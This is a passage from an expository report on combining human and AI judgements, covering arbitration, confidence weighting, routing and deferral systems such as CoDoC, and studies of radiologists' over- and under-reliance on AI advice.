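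The team replayed the procedure on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The procedure was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people. In five of the six, people's answers were more similar to each other than to the AI's, so the second person often repeated the first person's mistake.

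The procedure did better against human groups, beating a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. An organisation that already pays several people to judge each case could gain a lot by replacing one of them with an AI. If it could legally and ethically let the AI decide alone, then, based on these six datasets, accuracy would not be a reason to add people.

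*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct check of the break-even on a larger scale, with ten datasets and more than 41,000 human judgements. The AI was right and the first human wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%, so the AI was right in about 62% of disputes. The second human, who acted as arbiter, sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right, but sided with the first human in only 47% of those where the AI was wrong. The arbiter was therefore right in about 62% of disputes on average, which is almost exactly the break-even, and the whole procedure was about as accurate as the AI alone.

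The 47% also suggests that an average colleague would have failed to repeat many of the first human's successes against the AI. A better arbiter helps with these, and using one is practical because fewer than half of cases are disputed (22% for book reviews and 49% for deceptive hotel reviews). In five of the datasets, the team sorted people into thirds by their unaided accuracy and compared arbitration with showing the first person the AI's answer. When the arbiter came from the top third, arbitration was better by 5.6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the first person's ability. When the arbiter came from the bottom third, it was worse by 1 to 3.3 points.

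### Weighing the readers' confidence

Comparing the two readers' confidence can settle some disagreements without an arbiter. Suppose a human puts the chance of disease at 70% and the AI puts it at 20%, in a group where half the patients are sick. If the two readers' evidence is unrelated, the combined odds are the product of their odds, 70/30 × 20/80 = 0.58, which is a 37% chance of disease. The combined answer agrees with the AI because the AI's estimate is further from 50%. If the AI's estimate were 40%, the combined chance would be 61%, and the answer would agree with the human.

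Multiplying the two readers' odds counts their shared evidence twice, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls correlation neglect. If both readers rely on the same faint shadow, the second opinion adds little information.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, correct for the overlap by estimating it from past cases. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs and gave a probability for every category. The team's model treats each reader's confidence as a noisy signal of the right answer and estimates the correlation between the two signals. This was about 0.4 between a human and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65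 to 0.75 between two networks.

On the most distorted photographs, a human-network pair was right 63.6% of the time when the combining model used only the two chosen categories. Adding the human's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the network's confidence instead raised it to 70.7%. Accuracy was 74.8% when the model used both confidences and corrected for the categories that each reader tends to confuse. On the least distorted photographs, the full model raised accuracy from 89.5% to 93.3%.

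Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a pair of one human and one network beats both a pair of humans and a pair of networks. This happened only when the human and the network were about equally accurate. Comparing these pairs is useful for someone choosing a second reader, but it doesn't test whether the mixed pair beats the better single reader.

A much simpler rule can do the same job. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use logistic regression. For a choice between two options, the probability that the first is right is

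p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b₀ + b₁ × human's signed confidence + b₂ × AI's signed confidence

A reader's signed confidence is positive if that reader chose the first option and negative otherwise. The weights b₁ and b₂ come from past cases and are larger for readers whose confidence has better predicted the correct answer.

The researchers tested this on a task in which neuroscientists and three language models had to tell a real research abstract from a copy with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the 171 neuroscientists, but adding a human's answer improved every team of one or more models. Without the confidence ratings, teams of humans and models no longer consistently beat the models. This is expected for a pair, because when two readers choose between two options in arbitrary order, a weighted vote without confidence follows whichever reader has the larger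 weight.

Confidence made no such difference when the team applied its rule to the photographs from the earlier study, apparently because the networks gave high scores to almost everything. The neuroscience result is also limited because Yáñez and colleagues chose test items and models that kept the gap between humans and AI small. They expected that people would have little to add to a far superior AI.

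All these methods require a human to read every case. They save the cost of an arbiter but not that of the first reading.

### Pooling ranked lists of diagnoses

Pooling is easier when a question has many possible answers, because two readers who are both wrong seldom give the same answer. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 responses from physicians on an online training platform. Each response contained one diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for the same cases.

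The team first matched the free-text answers to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease counted as one. They then divided each source's weight by the rank it gave a diagnosis, and added up the results for each diagnosis. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists the clot first and heart failure second. The clot scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, pneumonia scores 1 and heart failure scores 0.6, so the clot tops the combined list. The team learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. They gave all physicians the same weight because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

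A physician and a model together did better than either alone, even though four of the five models beat the average physician. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those, most often in first place. Physicians missed it in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. These figures imply that a physician could add the right diagnosis to the list of the model with the fewest misses in roughly 10% to 13% of all cases.

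Larger groups of people added more but took more time. A group of five physicians missed the right diagnosis in 22% of cases, and listed it in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model had missed. The models' diagnoses also resembled each other more than they resembled physicians' diagnoses, especially when the models were wrong. In a group of both physicians and models, wrong diagnoses were therefore spread across many diseases, while right ones agreed.

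The gain may be smaller in clinics today. The platform's editors chose cases for their teaching value, so very common and very rare problems were probably underrepresented, and Zöller and colleagues regard their improvement as an upper bound for clinical practice. All five models also date from early 2024 or before. Adding a physician improved the best of them least, and current models are much stronger.

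### Routing on confidence

Routing can save human time because the human reads only some of the cases. In the simplest version, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is above a set threshold, and the human decides the rest. Whether this works depends on the calibration of the AI's confidence (whether stated confidence matches average accuracy) and its discrimination (whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones).

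An AI's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for routing. Suppose the AI in the example reports 85% confidence in every answer. This matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 150 answers are wrong. A router relying on that confidence would choose cases for the human no better than at random. Handing over 200 random cases would replace about 170 correct answers from the AI with about 152 from the human.

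Suppose the AI's confidence is 92.5% in 800 cases and 55% in the other 200, and that it is right at those rates. It still gets 850 right, but 90 of its 150 errors are among the 200 low-confidence cases. Across all 1,000 cases, the human is right on 40% of the AI's errors and on 82% of the cases the AI gets right. If those rates also held among the low-confidence cases, the human would get about 127 of the 200 right and the AI 110. Routing these cases to the human would raise accuracy from 85% to 86.7% with only 200 human readings.

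The same rates determine where the threshold should be. When the AI's confidence is c, handing a case to the human gains 0.40 × (1 − c) correct answers on average and loses 0.18 × c, so this helps only if c is below about 69%. If the AI had been 70% confident in each of 400 cases, routing them all to the human would have gained about 48 correct answers and lost about 50.

People also tend to struggle with the cases on which an AI has low confidence. On the X-rays with old scars, for example, the AI and the human were each right only 65% of the time. A useful confidence score must therefore identify the cases on which the human would do better, which is harder than separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

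Poor calibration does less damage to a threshold rule than to a rule that multiplies the two readers' odds. If the AI reported 99% and 90% confidence instead of 92.5% and 55%, it would be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 95% would still select the same 200 cases. A designer can find that threshold from past results. If the workflow multiplied the odds instead, the AI's exaggerated odds would far outweigh the human's. Terms vary between papers. Yáñez and colleagues call confidence calibrated when it rises with accuracy, which this report calls discrimination.

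### Learning when to defer

A threshold takes the AI as given. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced, includes the human's answers in the AI's training. The aim is to minimise the errors of the whole system:

system errors = AI's errors on the cases it keeps + human's errors on the cases it hands over

This training does not penalise the AI for errors on cases it hands over to people, so the AI can specialise in cases that people find hard.

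Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that answers the question together with a "rejector" that decides whether to hand the case to the expert. They need only a sample of the expert's past decisions. Because the number of errors changes in jumps as the model changes, it is hard to minimise directly. They therefore minimise a smooth substitute, and prove that it leads to the best deferral rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. Real models have limited flexibility, and according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), training with a family of loss functions that extends this approach is not guaranteed to find a perfect division of labour, even if the models under consideration include one.

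Hospitals usually cannot retrain a commercial AI, so Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, a deferral system that needs only the AI's confidence score (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022).

1. Collect a tuning set of past cases, each with the AI's score, the clinician's answer and the reference standard.
2. Fix the AI's cut-off, and decide how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity.
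3. Estimate the distribution of the AI's scores in four groups: sick patients the clinician flagged, sick patients the clinician cleared, healthy patients the clinician flagged and healthy patients the clinician cleared.
4. Smooth these distributions, so that one odd case doesn't create a gap or a spike.
5. At each score, calculate the clinician's advantage, which is the weighted gain from using the clinician's answer instead of the AI's.
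6. Defer to the clinician wherever the advantage is positive, and let the AI decide the rest.

The AI flags every patient who scores just above the cut-off, so deferring these cases to the clinician changes the outcome only for patients the clinician would clear. In a tuning set of 800 healthy and 200 sick patients, for example, the clinician might clear 30 healthy and 4 sick patients in this score range. Deferring would then raise specificity by 3.75 percentage points and lower sensitivity by 2. The system would defer if the two measures had equal weight, but if sensitivity counted double, the loss would count as 4 points and the AI would keep these cases.

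The smoothing is there because tuning sets contain few sick patients. With so few, many thresholds give identical results, and a designer cannot tell which will work on new patients. The team chose the amount of smoothing on separate cases, then tested the finished system on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
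| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The settings for specificity provide the clearer evidence of complementarity. With the first reader, CoDoC cut the false-alarm rate from 6.1% for the AI alone to 3.5%, at almost the same sensitivity, and a human read only 15% of the mammograms. With double reading, it had higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than the usual procedure, and saved 1.4 human readings per woman. With the settings for sensitivity, CoDoC found more cancers than the corresponding human readers did without it, but raised more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues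 describe the specificity of these settings as "non-inferior", but they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, which is large when most women screened are healthy.

CoDoC also helped on an American dataset where the AI was much weaker than the radiologists. It kept the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and cut their false-alarm rate from 15.5% to 9.1%, although the test set contained only about 30 women with cancer. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms with three of five commercial programs. With the other two, the team found that no deferral rule based on the program's confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. Those two programs' scores apparently did not identify the cases on which clinicians would have done better.

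The team used stored answers, so no clinician knew that the AI had handed over a case. Google DeepMind (2023), one of the system's developers, describes the medical setting as hypothetical. A radiologist who receives only the cases an AI is unsure about may read them differently than they would as part of a normal workload.

### Why calibrated readers offer no guarantee

CoDoC requires past cases that both readers have judged. A fixed formula that combines a well-calibrated probability from each reader is easier to set up, but no such formula is safe for every population, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

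Their theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the readers' calibrated probabilities into a yes/no answer. They call a rule reliable if, in every population, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate reader. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same reader, except when another reader is completely certain (a stated probability of exactly 0 or 1) or in exact ties, which don't affect accuracy.

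A small invented population shows how sensible rules can fail.

| Patients | Reader A's probability of disease | Reader B's probability of disease | Actually sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 15 | 20% | 20% | 5 |

Both readers are perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients to whom reader A gives a 90% chance of being sick, 90 are sick, and of the 25 to whom A gives 20%, five are sick. The same is true of B. Each reader alone is right on 110 of the 125 patients, or 88%. The readers disagree on 20 patients, with one giving 90% and the other 20%. A rule that follows the more confident reader flags all 20, because 90% is further from 50% than 20% is. All 20 are healthy, so the rule is right on only 100 patients, or 80%. Averaging the two probabilities gives each disputed patient 55%, so it also flags all 20.

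The readers' probabilities are accurate on average but not among the patients they disagree about. Anyone with paired results from this population would see that these disputed patients are healthy, and could reach 96% by calling a patient positive only when both readers do. In another population the disputed patients might all be sick, and this rule would miss them all.

The theorem is about guarantees, so it does not imply that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around it. Either the readers' errors are independent, or the designer has paired data that show how the readers behave together. Independence is hard to ensure with people and AI, which leaves paired data. They also suggest a modest use of the exception for certainty, in which one reader makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. This is safe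 only if the overriding reader is right whenever it is certain, so even a calibrated confidence of 95% is not enough.

### Conditions for beating both readers

Campagner and colleagues start from the disputes themselves and derive an exact test. If agreed answers stand, the combination and the AI can differ only where the human's answer prevails in a dispute. Therefore

combination's lead over the AI = disputes where the human rightly prevails − disputes where the human wrongly prevails

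combination's lead over the human = disputes where the AI rightly prevails − disputes where the AI wrongly prevails

The combination beats both readers exactly when both differences are positive, meaning that each reader's answer is right more often than wrong in the disputes where it prevails. If the AI is the more accurate reader, only the human's overrides need checking, because a combination that beats the AI must also beat the human. This test is equivalent to the break-even for an arbiter, but it also shows which kind of decision is going wrong.

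The team applied the test to its seven clinical studies, in which each clinician acted as arbiter in their own disputes with the AI.

| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Final decision | Human prevailed: right / wrong | AI prevailed: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (simulated AI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (simulated AI) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
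| Bleeding risk on endoscopy (simulated AI) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Small-bowel lesions (simulated AI) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis (simulated AI) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal X-rays (real AI) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Colorectal endoscopy (real AI) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

The knee study fails the test because the radiologists were right 202 times and wrong 238 times when they overrode the AI. They resolved 49% of the 507 disputes correctly, while the AI was right in 56%. The colorectal study meets both conditions. The endoscopists resolved 69% of disputes correctly, compared with 58% if they had always kept their first answer.

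Clinicians sometimes changed an answer that the AI had just confirmed. In the colorectal study, these changes corrected 245 wrong answers and made 173 right ones wrong. Campagner and colleagues prove that the two conditions are still sufficient if such changes correct at least as many errors as they introduce. In the spinal study, they corrected 10 errors and introduced 16. The combination was still more accurate than either reader alone, because the human's overrides had gained 36 correct answers relative to the AI, and switches to the AI's answer had gained 33 relative to the human. In the colitis study, more than half of the small gain over the clinicians came from changes to agreed answers, so the final accuracy overstates the benefit of resolving disagreements.

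In all four failures the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all three successes it was less accurate. Clinicians seem to have overridden the AI too often in the failures. In each one, they kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disputes, and most of those decisions were wrong. The radiologists in the knee study kept their own answer in 87% of disputes, while the endoscopists in the colorectal study did so in only 47%. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, don't fit well with their explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

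The comparison is also uneven, because all four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one. A real program's mistakes may be easier to recognise than ones researchers planted. The largest gain, in the spinal study, came from only seven orthopaedists.

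## What happens when the person sees the AI's answer

In the invented example, the human is right on 60 of the AI's 150 errors when the readers work separately. That number will probably change if the human sees the AI's answer before deciding. The person may adopt some of the AI's errors, so that cases only the human would have got right become shared errors. They may also reject some of the AI's corrections, or treat the AI's agreement as new evidence when both relied on the same faint shadow. Counts from independent readings therefore show only the potential gain from pairing the readers.

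### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means that the person keeps a wrong answer when the AI's answer is right. To measure both, researchers split the cases by whether the AI was right, then compare the person's accuracy with and without its help in each group. Suppose the human in the example judges the same 1,000 yes/no cases again, this time with the AI's answers on the screen.

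| | AI right (850 cases) | AI wrong (150 cases) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human unaided** | 700 (82%) | 60 (40%) | 760 (76%) |
| **Human with AI's answer** | 800 (94%) | 30 (20%) | 830 (83%) |

With the AI's advice, the human got 100 more answers right where the AI was right and 30 fewer where it was wrong. If the human never changed an answer that the AI had confirmed, they accepted 100 of the AI's 150 possible corrections (an under-reliance rate of one in three) and gave up 30 of the 60 answers that only they had right (an over-reliance rate of one in two). The human's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, but copying the AI would have raised it further, to 85%.

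The unaided baseline matters because an AI's errors tend to fall on hard cases. Where the AI is wrong, this human would have got 40% of cases right without help and got 20% right after seeing the AI's answer. The advice therefore caused 30 of the 120 wrong answers in that group. Without unaided readings, researchers might blame it for all 120 and infer severe over-reliance.

A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham made this comparison with mammograms in 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined the cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used the AI. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop, because the readers had a median of 14 years'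 experience according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, which appears to describe the same experiment.

Over-reliance may not explain the whole drop. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas adopting the AI's errors would have lowered it. The readers flagged fewer cases in both groups when they had the AI, so they may have become more reluctant to flag anything. The AI marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score beside a mark may also have reassured them. In one healthy case, with marks scoring 10 and 35, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided and two did so with the AI.

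The AI's advice was also wrong in 28 of the 60 test cases, a far higher share than in ordinary work. If an AI missed 10% of cancers in practice, a 32-point drop in readers' sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, and readers would need to gain about 3.6 points on the other 90% to break even.

### Radiologists who moved towards the AI without improving

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and state the probability of each abnormality. The team varied whether the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results), or both. The AI, a program called CheXpert, used only the image. The reference standard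 was the average opinion of five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history.

The team used three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third designs show how a radiologist's view of the same patient changes with the AI's answer.

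The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average error did not fall significantly. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Some of that gain may come from the reference standard, because the specialists who set it had read the same history.

The AI's answer made little difference on average because its gains and losses offset each other. It helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when the AI gave a mid-range probability. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there. More evidence can't make people do worse on average if they weigh it correctly, so the radiologists must have been weighing it wrongly.

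To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise their beliefs:

log odds with the AI = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log odds without the AI

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its output should multiply the odds of disease. A radiologist who weighs everything correctly would have a weight of 1 on both the AI's evidence (b) and their own assessment (d). The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output, based on evidence unrelated to the radiologist's, should multiply the odds by 10. The correct answer is 71%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would reach only 35%.

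This first error, which the team calls automation neglect, doesn't explain why the AI's answer did harm, because a person who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction. The second error, treating the AI's output as unrelated to what the radiologist had already seen, can explain the harm. The model fitted best when it assumed that radiologists made this error, although both sources of information came from the same X-ray.

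### Counting the same evidence twice

This second error is a form of correlation neglect. An example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how much independence matters. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a human and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. If only one reader's opinion is available and that reader flags a person, the chance that the person has the disease is 6.5%. If both readers flag the person and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

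Suppose the readers share some evidence, so that the AI flags one in ten of the healthy people whom the human wrongly flags, instead of one in 100. If they both flag as many sick people as before, two flags mean a 33% chance of disease. If they always flag the same people, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who ignores the correlation would estimate 83% in every case.

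The paper also calculates the cost of correlation neglect for someone who estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and makes no other mistake. It measures each source's information by its precision, and the precisions of unrelated sources add up. With the AI's advice, the person's average squared error is

error = 1 ÷ T + 2λτ ÷ T²

where τ is the AI's precision, T is the total precision of the AI, the human and what was known beforehand, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. The first term is the error if nothing overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap. In the table below, the human's precision and the prior precision are both 1, and 60% of the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's.

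| AI's precision | Error of AI alone | Error of human alone | Human with AI, neglecting the correlation | Human with AI, weighing it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes this person slightly worse. An AI as good as the human produces complementarity, but the strongest of the three AIs would do better alone. Someone who weighed the advice correctly would beat both readers in every row of the table. In this model, advice always helps if less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's. With the precisions in the table, complementarity is impossible when the overlap exceeds 75%, however good the AI is.

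Correlation neglect can make a person revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 40%. The AI reports 25%. Because 25% is well above the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's answer as independent evidence will raise the estimate, to 67% if they give it full weight. But if the AI has examined the same shadow and reached only 25%, its answer may be a reason to lower the estimate.

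Agarwal and colleagues found this pattern among radiologists, who on average raised their own probabilities when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, although weighing it correctly would have lowered them. In the 23% of assessments where neglecting the correlation would move the radiologist's probability in the wrong direction, the AI's answer increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25% where neglect would move it in the right direction and not too far, the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52%, where neglect would move it in the right direction but possibly too far, the error rose by 0.032. These effects almost cancel out, so the average error across all assessments barely changed.

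The team then calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read each case, given how the radiologists had actually behaved. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the best policy involved a radiologist in at most 51% of cases, even when a missed diagnosis was assumed to be extremely harmful. In most of those cases, the radiologist did best without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists gave the AI's answer the right weight, the best policy would send far more cases to a radiologist who could see it. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read a case in the same way if they knew the AI had passed it on. It is also based on an AI published in 2019, and a stronger one would probably read more cases alone.

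### Five years of AI in a hospital system

Radiologists may learn to use an AI better over months or years of ordinary work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a hospital system that introduced an AI at eight sites from 2019 to 2022. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed the radiologist an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted.

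Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the scans where it found no clot and in 84% of those where it flagged one. Part of this gap is to be expected, because most patients scanned for a suspected clot don't have one. Even a radiologist who ignored the AI would agree with most of its negative results.

Radiologists rejected the AI's flags on 30% of flagged scans in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists could have been learning or increasingly deferring to the AI. Without a reference standard, we cannot tell which from the rejection rate. If 20 of every 100 flags were false alarms, for example, radiologists who rejected 30 would have wrongly rejected at least 10, and those who rejected 12 would have wrongly accepted at least 8. The falling rate could therefore mean that radiologists went from relying on the AI too little to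 relying on it too much.

People also vary widely around these averages. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. Agreement with the AI was highest, at 91%, among those who opened a moderate share of the alerts by hovering over them. It was 81% among those who opened few, perhaps because they ignored the AI, and also 81% among those who opened many, perhaps because they checked it closely.

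Repeat scans offer a partial check on who was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI did not flag. In 54% of these repeat scans, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a repeat scan, and doctors probably chose them because of their symptoms.

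### Overturning an AI's opinion and a colleague's

People may also respond differently to the same advice depending on whether it comes from an AI or a colleague. Sossavi and colleagues tested this in a double-reading experiment with mammograms from 220 women. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the areas the first reader had marked. The first reader was the AI for about half of each radiologist's cases and one of five other radiologists for the rest. The marks all looked alike, and the team revealed their source in a random half of cases.

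| First reader | First reader's own accuracy | Final accuracy | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 74.0% | 80.8% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.5% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The second readers raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points over the AI's and by only half a point over their colleagues', but the AI had started more than 10 points behind. When the team adjusted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading (odds ratio 2.14, 95% interval 1.45 to 3.15). The second readers were therefore more likely to overturn the AI's errors than their colleagues'. Final accuracy was still lower after an AI reading because the AI had made many more errors, most of them false alarms.

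Part of the reason for the doubled odds may be that the AI's errors were easier to recognise. Second readers correctly dismissed 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Second readers' attitudes seem to matter too, since telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a human raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42%, averaged over both kinds of first reader.

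Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, roughly 8% of those it found, but none that a colleague had marked. This resembles recall decisions in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, where panels gave an AI's flags less weight than a radiologist's. Distrust of AI cannot be the only cause in the French experiment, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know that the AI had read first. Most of these cancers were small or subtle, so the radiologists might have doubted them whoever had marked them.

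### Average results across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and AI together outperformed the human alone by 0.46 when the human was the stronger of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show the same pattern. Margondai and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but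 the doctors rejected or overlooked most of what it could have added.

Some of the 0.23 shortfall in the meta-analysis may come from its benchmark, which is the score of whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. Researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, so luck tends to inflate its score, especially in small experiments where the two perform about equally well. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workflow, and most used simple AI systems that are now out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI, notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

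In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 studies that reported these experiments. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer. Only ten studies had any conditions with feedback.

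| Conditions | Without feedback (95% interval) | With feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The figures are values of g against the better party. Feedback seems to help most when the AI explains its answers, perhaps because people can then learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations, and none of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the most important work. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may wait two years to find out whether the decision was right.

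The age of the AI systems is a weaker objection, because newer AI shows the same pattern. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

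The shortfall was estimated from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the rest did not include a measurement of the AI alone. Experiments that include this measurement may differ from those that don't. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the calculation that radiologists and AI should usually divide cases instead of sharing them. This finding, too, is a correlation between studies and not an experimental result.

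The two reanalyses seem to disagree about explanations, but they use different baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues compared assisted people with unaided people and found that people gained more from an AI that explained its answers. Berger and colleagues compared assisted people with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and found that explanations without feedback were associated with a larger shortfall. Both findings could be true if explanations persuade people to follow the AI more often without helping them to spot its errors.

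### Answer first, advice first or evidence only

A workflow designer can also choose whether and when the person sees the AI's answer. In an answer-first design, the person records an initial assessment, then sees the AI's answer and may revise the assessment. In an advice-first design, the person sees the AI's answer from the start. In an evidence-only design, the person sees relevant material, such as a passage from the patient's record, but not the AI's answer.

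Answer-first designs keep the AI from influencing a person's first assessment, so researchers and managers can see which answers the advice changed. They also require a person to read every case in full. Their main risk seems to be under-reliance on the AI, because people may defend an answer once they have committed to it. Campagner and colleagues' seven studies all used this order, and clinicians overrode the AI too often in four of them, perhaps for this reason.

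*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how well people in an answer-first design can spot bad advice. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them to verify the AI's scores instead of copying them, but did not reveal that some had been replaced with scores that were wrong by at least two points.

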